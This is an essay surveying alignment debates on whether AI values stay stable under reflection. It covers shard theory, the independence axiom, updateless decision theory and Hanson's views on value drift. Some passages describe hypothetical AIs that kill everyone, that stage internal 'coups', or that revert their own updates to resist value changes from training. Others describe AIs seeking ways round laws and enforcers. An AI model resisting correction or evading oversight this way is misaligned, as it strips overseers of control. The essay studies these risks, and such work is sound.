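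Turner added that the agent would use its existing values to choose the utility function. Suppose the agent could foresee that maximising some function would fill half the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs and the other half with objects that barely count as diamonds. Its shards would then count against that function, and it would choose another. Turner also doubted that the agent would spend much effort working out what to do in bizarre situations it never expected to meet.

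Dai asked why the agent wouldn't just adopt an explicit utility function that fully represented both values. The two shards would then never obstruct each other again, even in situations nobody had foreseen, and the agent could easily merge with others like it. He also had three worries about Turner's safeguard:

- The shards might choose a bad function by mistake, since they needn't be very clever or rational. Turner's agent rejects only the bad results that it can foresee.
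- The function might suit the AI but not people. To be safe for us, the AI's shards might have to match ours not only in what they favour but also in their relative strength.
- Competition might force AIs to become more like maximisers before they were ready, or to build riskier AIs that were more competitive. People find it hard to stop their own arms race for similar reasons.

Earlier in the exchange, Dai had said that a goal-directed optimiser was his best guess at what a mature and reflectively stable intelligence would look like, though he didn't rule out finding some other stable structure. He had been less cautious the year before, when he told McCluskey that an AI with shard-like values was not reflectively stable. Turner thought that AIs could certainly learn to make long-term plans, but he saw no good reason to expect the particular internal structure that Dai assumed.

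### Less waste, but which values?

Turner's argument gives the robot a reason to stop daydreaming, but much less guidance about what to do with the time it saves. Suppose the robot currently looks after 5 dogs and finds 5 diamonds a month. One schedule would let it look after 6 dogs and find 7 diamonds, which is an improvement by the standards of both shards. Another would let it look after 8 dogs and still find 5 diamonds, which is also better than daydreaming.

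Neither new schedule beats the other on both counts, so the choice depends on how many diamonds a dog is worth. Counting everything in diamonds gives these totals:

| Value of one dog | 6 dogs and 7 diamonds | 8 dogs and 5 diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Half a diamond | 10 | 9 |
| One diamond | 13 | 13 |
| Two diamonds | 19 | 21 |

A robot that adopts the rate in the bottom row will choose the extra dogs. It will refuse to switch to the rate in the top row, because it would then choose the other schedule and lose 2 points by its current rate. A robot that adopts the top rate will refuse to switch to the bottom one for the same reason. Both utility functions are reflectively stable, and the robot could reach either from the same starting point.

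The robot might choose a rate according to whichever shard is more active at the time. It would adopt a rate that favours dogs if it were near the kennel, or one that favours diamonds if it were near the mine. It would then keep that rate wherever it went.

A fair bargain between the shards wouldn't remove the problem either. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, measured from what each side would get if the bargaining failed. If failure means going back to 5 dogs and 5 diamonds, the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for the first schedule and 3 × 0 = 0 for the second, so the first wins. But suppose that, without a deal, the robot would daydream more and find only 3 diamonds. The products are then 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the second wins.

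Turner expects trade to ease many conflicts of this kind. If some comets are better for making staples and others for making diamonds, an AI that wants both products can use each comet for what it suits. The AI would get more of both, but it would still have to decide what to do with a comet that suited both equally well.

The robot may not need an exchange rate. If it has a preferential gap between the two new schedules, it can pick either. Thornley's rule would stop it from going back to daydreaming, and the gap would remain. So the wish to avoid waste doesn't determine the robot's final values, or show by itself that it will end up with a utility function.

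### Training an AI to love diamonds

Turner had described the whole process in more detail in October 2022, in a story about training an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, which he chose because they are far simpler than human values. The story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone, since the only aim is an AI that cares about diamonds when it is stupid and still does when it is clever.

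The AI first learns to predict sensory data and to imitate people, some of whom are seeking diamonds. It therefore has a concept of a diamond before its trainers start rewarding it for approaching one. They also penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, so that "go to shiny things" won't work as well as "go to diamonds". Then they give it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, that each end with a diamond.

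The AI also faces gambles. It gets a penalty for taking two diamonds for certain and a reward for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the AI learns to act a little more like a maximiser of expected diamonds.

Eventually, the AI understands its training and realises that further updates could change what it wants. It has also picked up other shards, which favour power, games, human approval and reward itself. Turner imagines that one of these might stage an "internal coup" by getting the AI to rewrite itself while that shard is in control. To prevent this, the AI tests each update on a copy of itself and goes back to an earlier version if its values start to drift.

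Finally, the AI resolves the conflicts among its shards. For example, it likes looking at diamonds, so it may stay near one and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred others far away. If it fetched those first, it would have more diamonds and could still look at them afterwards. Turner calls this settlement a "values handshake", and it leaves the AI with a single stable utility function. The AI values diamonds highly but isn't a pure diamond maximiser, which Turner thinks would be very hard to make.

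### Soares's critique

In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares (2022) replied that this training would produce "an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds". He argued that to make it intelligent, the trainers would have to give it tasks that require thought, and these would reward goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks did require thought. He agreed that the AI would acquire other goals, but saw no reason for them to replace the diamond goal.

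Soares also expected that any interest in diamonds would split into separate interests in glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why the AI would value these instead of diamonds, rather than in addition to them. He accepted that the diamond-shard might not form properly, and considered this one of the most likely ways his plan could fail.

The most important objection for stability is that an AI's values may change when it reflects on them. Soares observed that most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, though they could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about people she can't see, or she might decide that her reluctance to kill people in front of her is just squeamishness. The strength of a feeling doesn't determine whether it survives reflection. A person may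 greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what survives.

Turner replied that an AI that bases its decisions mainly on diamonds would never adopt a utility function that led to no diamonds. He said that a shard can disappear by conflicting directly with other powerful shards, as a hatred of outsiders conflicts with kindness. But he agreed that the process seemed sensitive in some ways and needed much more serious thought, including "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

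Turner's reply is convincing if the diamond-shard controls the AI's choice of utility function. Soares objects that it might not, even if it has controlled nearly everything the AI has done until then. For example, a robot could spend 90% of its day looking after dogs and still give them little weight when it redesigns itself.

In the comments, the two sides argued about evolution. One reader asked whether people would stop having children as they got cleverer, just because evolution had also made them curious. Another pointed out that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that they spend their money on other things, use contraception and keep pets. If each generation fails to replace itself, the number of descendants will eventually approach zero. But as the first reader replied, most people in rich countries still have children. People who choose not to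 are usually following their own values, so the comparison with evolution is better evidence about whether training produces the intended values than about whether an agent keeps the ones it has.

### Which shards survive reflection

One commenter on Soares's post thought that the final utility function would mostly reflect the one or few shards most involved in reflection, rather than a weighted compromise among all of them. A shard that favours doing science or gaining power would have an advantage, because it would already be tied to the planning the AI uses when it first thinks about itself. An urge to eat ice cream on seeing it would have little influence. The AI might treat such an urge as a quirk to plan around, much as people do, rather than as a value to preserve.

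Another participant in these discussions reported a similar attitude to his own mind. If he could modify himself, he would keep a few aims, such as doing good, gaining power or money and becoming very skilled at something, and remove his desires for good food and revenge. This worried him because the aims he would keep were the ones that felt most like maximising something.

Trainers may be able to influence which shards win. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that reflection is a context like any other, so trainers could put the AI in situations where it reflects and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. It is unclear how far diamond-seeking learned in mazes would carry over to reflection without this extra training.

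Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023), where "magic" means any step we don't yet know how to carry out, adds a problem of timing. An AI that starts to reflect too early may lock in goals that are too simple, while one that starts too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Steiner compares locking in values to a person avoiding heroin because they know how strongly it would stimulate their brain's reward system.

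A reader replied that he could reflect on his goals and still change his moral views, so his own values weren't locked in. Steiner answered that this doesn't show an AI's values will develop equally well by default. Turner thought forming good values might be easy and doubted there was only one narrow window between too early and too late, though he agreed that nobody could be confident of this yet.

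Thane Ruthenis gave a different account in 2022, in which a planner does the reflecting on behalf of the shards. Ruthenis wanted to explain how people can change their behaviour so quickly. Someone who has eaten pork since childhood may give it up after hearing an argument that pigs are sentient, even though any new shard against eating it would be far weaker than the old shard for eating it. Someone trapped in a dictatorship can pretend to have whatever values the authorities demand. Ruthenis concluded that people have a general ability to plan, which tries to satisfy their shards as a whole and can override any one of them.

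The planner has to turn the shards into goals, and it can often do this in more than one reasonable way. A person who is terrified of spiders might regard the fear as an unwanted reflex and try to get rid of it, or decide that she dislikes spiders. Someone brought up to follow certain rules might come to value the rules themselves, or see them as useful ways of making people happy. The dog-and-diamond robot could regard its daydreams as a bad habit or as a sign of how much it loves dogs.

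In this account, an agent can keep the same ultimate aim through enormous changes. A believer who loses her faith still tries to satisfy her shards, but in other ways. This stability is weak, because the aim hardly constrains what an agent ends up doing if it can also reinterpret its shards, create new ones and remove those that cause trouble.

Ngo's *Value systematization* suggests that an agent may reinterpret its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as utilitarians do when they derive most of their moral views from a concern for welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values. An agent that cares a lot about simplicity will accept big changes, while a more conservative one will keep more exceptions.

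The same starting values can therefore lead to different results. The robot's fondness for dogs might grow into a concern for all animals. It might also shrink to a concern for the two dogs it sees every day, which Ngo would call value concretization. He gives the human example of someone who at first cares about friendship in general and later cares mainly about particular friends. An AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents, while one that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to value power.

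Ngo also notes that people rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food. Similarly, an agent may not systematise some of its values, simply because nothing pushes it to.

### The gap between rules and agents

Ngo complained that advocates of shard theory neglect its most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Pope and Turner wrote that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat is. Ngo would rather study how simple rules combine into larger parts that pursue goals, and how those parts combine in turn, as in Minsky's picture of the mind. He thought that shard theory, as it stood, mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics.

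Another critic said that shard theory begins with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but says little about the stages in between. Researchers already had trouble explaining how a collection of heuristics could become a rational agent, and the critic thought shard theory had reproduced this problem within the agent, at the level of its shards.

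Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said he had unpublished ideas but had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because people kept telling him they already knew it. He decided to concentrate on experiments. Most of the posts on LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page are from 2022 and 2023. Only three are from 2025, and one of those is an invitation to apply for mentorship with Turner and his colleague Alex Cloud.

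AI models that write out their reasoning before answering have revived some interest in shard theory. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* covers how well the theory has held up, starting from nine theses that the LessWrong writer LawrenceC drew from it in 2022. One is that "agentic shards will seize power", meaning that the shards best at planning will come to control the agent.

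One commenter in that discussion says that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but describes animals better than it does adult humans. The commenter expects greater intelligence and reflection to break the theory's assumptions. A more intelligent system might come to maximise whichever goals won a complicated competition among its shards. It might also form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue reward.

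Another participant had made a similar criticism before noticing that LawrenceC counts the agentic shards' takeover as part of the theory. The participant wondered whether shard theory is meant to hold only until that takeover or afterwards as well. If it holds only until then, the robot's history with dogs and diamonds explains which values it ends up with, but something else has to keep those values stable.

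## The argument that reflective stability counts against utility functions

Dai told McCluskey in a 2023 thread that utility functions were the only reflectively stable carrier of value anyone knew of. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote in the same thread that he had rejected utility because of reflective stability. His argument is about ideal agents, so it doesn't depend on human minds or neural networks being messy.

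The argument is roughly that an agent that updates on evidence isn't reflectively stable. When such an agent sees a coin land tails, it revises its beliefs and also stops caring about what would have happened on heads. The usual case for the independence axiom describes an agent that updates in this sense, so a stable agent needn't accept the axiom. An agent that violates the axiom has no utility function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense.

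### Paying after losing the toss

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

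$$\tfrac12\times 10{,}000-\tfrac12\times 100=4{,}950$$

dollars, and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. After tails, an updating agent refuses, because paying would cost it 100 dollars and bring it nothing. So if it could edit its decision rule before the toss, it would make itself pay. It wants money before and after the edit, and changes only how it decides.

One commenter imagined a second being that gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent has a chance $p$ of meeting this being and otherwise meets Omega, paying Omega is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$. Paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below about one third. The best policy therefore depends on whom the agent expects to meet, but this doesn't vindicate the updating agent, which refuses Omega whatever $p$ is.

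LessWrong commenters devised a symmetric version of the problem to answer the objection that an agent that pays has just lost 100 dollars. Omega asks for 100 dollars however the coin lands, then gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that pays gains 9,900 dollars whether the coin lands heads or tails, while an agent that ignores the side that didn't come up gets nothing.

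Updating does no harm to an expected-utility maximiser in an ordinary gamble, where nobody reacts to what it would have done if the coin had landed differently. It can wait for the result and then choose. Updating causes problems when someone does react, even if they aren't a perfect predictor. Alice creates this problem because she would help the paperclip-making AI only if she could see that it would reward her afterwards.

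The edit also has limits, because an agent that rewrites itself on Monday has a reason to pay on tosses it hasn't seen yet, but not on Sunday's toss if it already knows that it lost.

### Why independence seems to follow

Allais's ticket-holders violate independence by taking the sure 2,400 dollars only when the 66 shared tickets also pay. Lotito describes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* how Howard Raiffa turned this kind of pattern into an argument in 1968 by splitting the problem into two stages.

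Suppose a ticket-holder first learns whether she has one of the 66 shared tickets. If she doesn't, she chooses between a sure 2,400 dollars and a 33 in 34 chance of 2,500. If she takes the sure money, she abandons the plan she made for the case where the shared tickets pay nothing, and if she takes the gamble, she abandons her plan for the other case.

Someone could exploit this. Suppose the shared tickets pay nothing, and she would take the sure money once she knew she didn't have one. Before the draw, she would pay a dollar to switch her plan from taking the sure money to gambling. If she then learned that she didn't have a shared ticket, she would pay another dollar to switch back.

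The economist Peter Hammond proved a general version in 1988. An agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and makes each choice by looking only at what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post that builds on Garrabrant's argument, points out that an agent can escape the money pump by giving up the second condition. The ticket-holder decides on the gamble before the draw and then takes it, even though she would have chosen the sure money if she had first faced the choice after the draw. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Machina (1989) had offered a similar solution in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

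Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, thinks resolute choice fails whether or not the ticket-holder's preference changes. If she still prefers the sure money when the time comes, she acts against her own preference by gambling. If she has changed her preference to fit the plan, she hasn't defended the one she started with. *On Money-Pump Arguments* replies that his case against resoluteness assumes that parts of the decision tree stop mattering once the agent has moved past them, which updatelessness denies.

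As with Thornley's rule, an agent that foresees the two payments has a reason to become resolute, whether or not rationality requires it. The argument for independence is therefore much weaker for an agent that can edit itself.

### One treat and two children

An agent whose preferences violate the independence axiom may strictly prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. An expected-utility maximiser can't, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its prizes' utilities, so it never exceeds the utility of the best prize.

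Suppose a parent has two children and one treat that can't be divided. Garrabrant's posts on what he calls geometric rationality, from late 2022, suggest a way to score the options. First work out each child's expected utility, then take the geometric average, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If getting the treat is worth 1 to a child and going without is worth 0, a lottery that gives the first child a chance $p$ scores

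$$V(p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Giving the treat to either child for certain scores $\sqrt{1\times0}=0$. A fair coin toss scores $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$, and a toss that gives one child a 90% chance scores 0.3.

This violates independence, just as preferring to toss a coin for the cake did in Ngo's example. The parent is indifferent between the two certain gifts but strictly prefers the fair toss to either.

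*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a later explanation of Garrabrant's posts, shows how multiplying utilities leads an agent to prefer mixed strategies. The parent has to calculate each child's expected utility before multiplying. If the parent instead multiplied the children's utilities within each outcome and then took the expected value, it would be using an ordinary utility function. Every lottery would then score 0, because one child always goes without, and the parent would have no reason to prefer one lottery to another.

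Maximising a geometric average can be consistent with having a utility function. Suppose a bet adds 50% to a gambler's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. It raises her wealth by 5% on average, but a win followed by a loss turns 100 dollars into 90. *On The Independence Axiom* presents the pursuit of long-run growth as a reason to give up independence. But for bets like this one, a gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, so the logarithm is her utility function. The parent's rule differs because it averages over people rather than over possible amounts of money.

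Like Ngo's coalition, a parent who decides again after the toss will want another toss, because handing over the treat now scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.5. If each toss destroyed a tenth of the remaining treat, only about a third would be left after ten tosses, and the parent would still want an eleventh. Before the first toss, the parent would have chosen to toss once and accept the result, so an agent with these preferences has a strong reason to stop updating.

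Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. He gives no figures, but these fit his description:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 10 |

If they can't go to California, Boston scores $\sqrt{2\times6}\approx3.5$ and Atlanta $\sqrt{4\times2}\approx2.8$, so they choose Boston. But suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and they must plan for both possibilities:

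| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| California, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 9.2 | 4.3 |

The chance of moving to California is already so good for Bob that he and Alice make her favourite city the fallback. If the offer never comes, they refuse to pay to move to Boston instead, though someone might expect them to. They still count the good prospects Bob had before they learned there was no offer.

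### Can a utility function include fairness?

A commenter proposed treating "Atlanta after the job fell through" as a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a job". A utility function could then give Alice's wishes more weight if the offer doesn't come. This reproduces the couple's choices, but it is close to the trick that made the choices in Allais's problem count as maximising expected utility.

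In the parent's case, the outcome would have to include the odds of the toss. "The first child got the treat after a 90–10 toss" would be worth 0.3, and "the first child got it after a fair toss" 0.5. A utility function over outcomes described this fully could fit any ranking of lotteries, so it is again only a description.

In 2012, the LessWrong writer Benja Fallenstein discussed a parent who wants to toss a coin to decide who gets a car, and argued that if the parent cares about the toss, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Suppose a parent with a treat to give away assigns 1 to any outcome in which a fair toss decided who got it, and 0 to the rest. This parent tosses once and is happy to hand over the treat, because another toss would not increase utility. So an agent can care about fairness, keep updating and still have a utility function that it has no reason to change.

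Garrabrant's parent differs slightly from this one in also thinking that a 60–40 toss is nearly as good as a fair one. But we can't conclude that someone violates independence just because she likes fair tosses. The couple is a better example for Garrabrant, because their fallback depends on how likely Bob was to go to California.

Another commenter objected to the couple's plan, suggesting that they could move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice, which might suit both of them better. Garrabrant agreed that they should do this if they could transfer utility freely, but he had chosen a large decision to make full compensation unlikely.

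### Dai's and Nesov's replies

Dai asked Garrabrant whether the disagreement was only about words, since updateless decision theory "still has utility functions, even though it doesn't have independence". In the usual version of the theory, the agent uses its initial probabilities to pick the policy with the highest expected utility, then follows it. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays because the policy of paying has an expected utility of 4,950 and the policy of refusing has an expected utility of 0.

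Paying in counterfactual mugging doesn't violate independence. It can seem to, because keeping 100 dollars is better than giving it away when considered alone, yet the agent gives it away when a coin toss adds the possibility of heads. But independence applies only if the added possibility is the same whether the agent pays or refuses, and here an agent that pays gets 10,000 dollars on heads while one that refuses gets nothing. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a problem for updating rather than for utility functions.

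Dai doubted independence as early as 2009, when he wrote in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that the axiom doesn't seem to make sense when an agent is unsure who or where in the world it is. For example, suppose two copies of a person wake up in identical rooms, and only one room contains a prize. Each copy might give itself a 50% chance of winning, but unlike in a coin toss, both outcomes are certain to happen, one to each copy. Caring how evenly the copies do is then much like caring how evenly two children do.

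Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later. He used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, but called this "a temporary placeholder". He has since said that, as far as he knows, the problem is still open.

Garrabrant replied to Dai that the disagreement might be mostly about words. He uses "utility function" only for agents that maximise expected utility, and wants to allow agents that strictly prefer a mixture to either of its parts. He also said he was looking for something more general than utility functions, not something incompatible with them. His geometric rule reduces to expected-utility maximisation when there is only one utility function to average.

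Nesov asked why an updateless agent would have a utility function. The arguments for expected utility require an agent's choices in many situations to be consistent with each other. But an updateless agent makes only one choice, when it picks its policy, so there are no other choices for it to be consistent with. To test the agent for independence, we would have to ask which policy it would pick if some policies were unavailable, and that never happens. In Nesov's view, an agent that becomes updateless therefore no longer has the reason it had for its utility function.

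However, losing the reason for acquiring a utility function isn't a reason to drop it. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser rewrites itself to be updateless before it meets Omega. It will use its current utility function to choose the new policy, and it gains nothing by making that policy geometric. The tiling results of Demski and colleagues also concern updateless agents that maximise expected utility, so an agent can be reflectively stable and have a utility function, at least under their assumptions.

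Nesov didn't wholly side with Garrabrant either. In an earlier discussion, he said that coherence must have some place in decision theory and that pure updatelessness lacks it. He considered expected utility "no more a mistake than updatelessness".

His point about the single choice also suggests that stability is rather easy to achieve. An agent that picks a single policy covering every situation, and then only carries it out, will keep to that policy however it ranked the alternatives. This is true of the geometric parent as well as of an expected-utility maximiser. In theory, then, Dai's claim that utility functions are the only known stable carrier of value is too strong. But this kind of stability requires an agent that can compare every possible policy before it learns anything, and that can't be persuaded to change its choice later.

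### Bargaining between possible values

An updateless agent may also fail to learn what it should value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) imagines an AI that will serve human values but doesn't yet know whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives each possibility a 50% chance and will find out which is true within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

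If only the actual universe counts, the best policy is to find out and make the right thing, which is worth $\tfrac12\times100+\tfrac12\times90=95$. But people might also care about what the AI would have done if they had valued something else. Suppose they care about that just as much:

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
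| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whatever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless AI makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. It is perfectly stable, and by the puppy-lovers' standards a disaster.

Demski's solution is to apply Nash's bargaining rule to the two possibilities. If $\pi_0$ is the policy an updating agent would follow, the AI chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

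$$\prod_i\big(\mathbb{E}_i[U\mid\pi]-\mathbb{E}_i[U\mid\pi_0]\big),$$

the product of their gains. It must consider only policies under which nobody loses, since two losses of 50 would otherwise multiply to an attractive 2,500. In the puppy case, $\pi_0$ already gives 100 and 90, and neither side can gain without the other losing. So the AI makes what people actually value.

This is the same multiplication that led Garrabrant's parent to toss a coin, but Demski's agent doesn't violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The bargain leaves no way to help one possibility without hurting another, so we can describe the AI as maximising expected utility with fairer starting probabilities in place of its honest ones. An agent can therefore be updateless and bargain between values without giving up a utility function.

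Demski points out a serious flaw in the method. If one possible set of values is the exact opposite of another, any policy that does better by one does worse by the other. The product is then 0 at best, and the AI can't tell a policy that helps all the other sets from one that helps none. A commenter also questioned the goal, suggesting that if people really care equally about both universes, always making rainbows may be right, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be right if people valued puppies and rainbows half and half, but not if they value one of them and don't yet know which.

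Demski's later *Coherent Care* separates two ways of judging a decision rule: by the advice it gives an agent in a particular situation, and by how well an agent built to follow it does across the whole problem. Updateless agents do best by the second test, but they need to keep their starting probabilities, while an updating agent needs only its current beliefs. Demski thinks this requirement may be a serious drawback when an agent's picture of the world changes, as it did for the agent in de Blanc's corridor. He allows for agents that are only partly updateless.

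*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raises doubts about whether anyone has a fully satisfactory way to build updateless agents, and about how much they would help with bargaining. In a game of chicken, for example, each driver would like to have a policy of never swerving, provided the other driver responds by swerving. Two agents that both adopt this policy before learning anything about each other will crash.

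### Which premise to deny

A defender of utility functions can accept most of Garrabrant's argument. Updating is unstable when others respond to what an agent would have done, and the money pump for independence works only on an agent that decides afresh at each choice. The argument is weakest where it moves from these claims to rejecting utility functions. A stable agent can satisfy independence even if it doesn't have to, and Garrabrant has said that rational agents can have utility functions but don't need them.

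The defender might also argue for independence without using money pumps. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* argued that the axiom only requires an agent to treat a lottery over lotteries as the overall chances it produces. But Garrabrant's parent does this and still violates independence. If one coin decides which of two further coins to toss, each child still has a 50% chance, and the parent scores the arrangement at 0.5.

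Fallenstein offered a better argument. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should look better already. The argument is persuasive for most purposes, but it assumes that we can judge a plan one result at a time, and the parent denies this. For someone who cares about each child's chances, the descriptions "the first child gets it" and "the second child gets it" both omit what was good about the toss.

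Garrabrant has said that nobody really understands decision theory yet, and that he is confident only that anyone who finds the usual style of argument for independence convincing should also accept arguments for updating, and so for being unstable. He doesn't expect AI systems to be updateless before people lose control of them, though he thinks systems that can inspect and easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless.

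His view offers little support to McCluskey's. The geometric parent has no utility function but can score every lottery over who gets the treat. An agent made of heuristics or shards would have to work out how to compare whole policies before it could commit to one.

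## Whether values ought to be stable

Dai had asked why people no longer seemed to care about reflective stability. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, answered him in the same 2023 thread. He agreed that nobody yet knew how learned systems would behave when they reflected on themselves, and said he was studying this in language models. But he doubted that the solution was "some perfected fixed point" at which an agent's values stop changing, because that didn't seem human. He wanted AI to copy as closely as possible the way people form and hold values.

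McCluskey is more relaxed. He wants his own values to become more stable, but he doesn't mind if they change moderately along the way, and he doesn't need a guarantee. He would leave reflective stability in machines to an AI that was smarter than people and already wanted what they wanted.

McCluskey's plan needs the AI to keep its good values until it has solved the problem. If each major rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling those values, they have about a 90% chance of surviving ten rewrites but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. The plan therefore looks reasonable if the AI works on stability first, and much worse if it spends the first hundred rewrites getting smarter. Dai had complained that supporters of shard theory hadn't explained how they would make things go well in the long run, and losing good values during rewrites is one way things could go badly.

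Pope's proposal has a similar gap. People's values change slowly, other people object when the changes go too far, and nobody can quickly edit their own brain. We therefore have little evidence about how the human way of forming values would work in a mind that could quickly edit itself.

### Descendants with different values

McCluskey had the impression that the economist Robin Hanson had always rejected the demand for reflective stability. Hanson's own writings are mostly about whole populations. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson quoted a warning that powerful AIs might destroy what we value, but replaced the machines with "descendants". He wrote that older generations often dislike the values of younger and more powerful ones, and that the faster the world changes, the more the values of overlapping generations will differ.

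Hanson developed the point in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). Human culture is very flexible, and over the last 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times the present rate, two hundred years of cultural change would take four years. People might then share the world with much stronger descendants whose values they found alien, even if nobody built an AI.

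In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) criticizes a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his paraphrase, they argue that a mind's training tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful, so a powerful AI will probably want things that lead it to kill us. Hanson replies that the same argument would condemn any descendants whom training or selection had changed. He also doubts both that training tells us nothing and that people can influence AIs only at the start.

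Readers disagreed about how predictable such changes are. One argued that evolution was always likely to produce a taste for ice cream, because any simple detector of nourishing food will also respond to things similar enough to that food. Another answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that human values would drift until our descendants made a world we considered worthless. Someone who cares about the future would then have a reason to want more control over human drift as well. Hanson's comparison of human and AI drift doesn't show that we should accept either.

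Hanson's alternative is to rely on institutions. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that sharing an acceptable law matters more in the long run than agreeing on the right values. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, adds that people have long used trade, contracts and treaties to keep the peace with strangers. On this view, an AI that came to prefer staples to paperclips would be little cause for alarm as long as it obeyed the law.

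But somebody has to enforce the law. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human institutions survive because something like 99% of people take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them, so the honest majority can catch the rest. If powerful AIs lacked this motive, the rules would have to hold even when the police, judges and vote-counters were all looking for ways round them, and Byrnes says that no existing rules come close to being that robust. So Hanson's proposal still depends on at least one value being widespread and fairly stable.

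Hanson doesn't welcome every change of values either, and has since warned that culture may be drifting in a harmful direction. A village can try a new fishing net and drop it if it catches fewer fish. A new norm is harder to test, because a whole community has to share it, and the test is whether that community grows or declines. Hanson thinks values have changed too fast in the last few centuries for selection among communities to keep up.

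If selection catches up, the resulting values may be very stable. Hanson predicted in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that, given enough selection, our distant descendants, biological or artificial, will simply value having more descendants. But such a value could last without any agent having preserved its original values, because the agents that wanted something else would have died out.

### An AI that can do philosophy

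Dai didn't want to freeze anyone's values. He feared that an AI might settle on a wrong answer and act on it forever. In Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), he pointed out that an AI with control over the far future would need to know what is worth creating. That depends on unsolved questions about consciousness, ethics and much else. He described three ways to build such an AI:

- Normative AI: the builders solve all the philosophical problems first and write the answers into the program.
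- Black-box metaphilosophical AI: the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to find answers, although its builders don't understand what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy.
- White-box metaphilosophical AI: the builders understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, and the AI does it itself.

Suppose each AI has to decide whether a person who copies herself a thousand times should get a thousand votes. The first AI has an answer only if its builders thought of the question. The second might run a simulation of a philosopher and adopt her conclusion, and the third would work through the arguments itself.

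Dai thought the first approach was hopeless in practice, because the builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem until the end of the universe. He considered the second risky because it is hard to test something one doesn't understand. Some versions also need a superhumanly powerful AI before they can produce any philosophy, so nobody could test them safely, and the AI might do great damage before it got its first answer.

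A commenter suggested defining the AI's goal as whatever a simulated team of researchers would eventually conclude. The AI could protect this definition without knowing what it implied, deal with the urgent dangers, and give the team as long as it needed. Dai doubted that anything so complicated could work the first time.

He judged the third approach the most promising, though only by comparison. Few people had tried to work out what philosophy is, so their failure was weak evidence that the task is impossible. But he saw no sign of progress, and he preferred to make people smarter first. In his more recent interview with Forethought, he was still discussing whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we trust AIs with questions about the long-run future.

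The third kind of AI could change its values a great deal. It might start out caring only about people and come to care about animals after considering the arguments. Dai could count that as a success if the arguments were good, but it would be a failure if a rival had changed the AI's mind by learning which arguments it found hard to resist. This AI doesn't need stable values, but it does need a fairly stable way of telling good arguments from bad ones, and any improvement to that method has to meet the method's existing standards.

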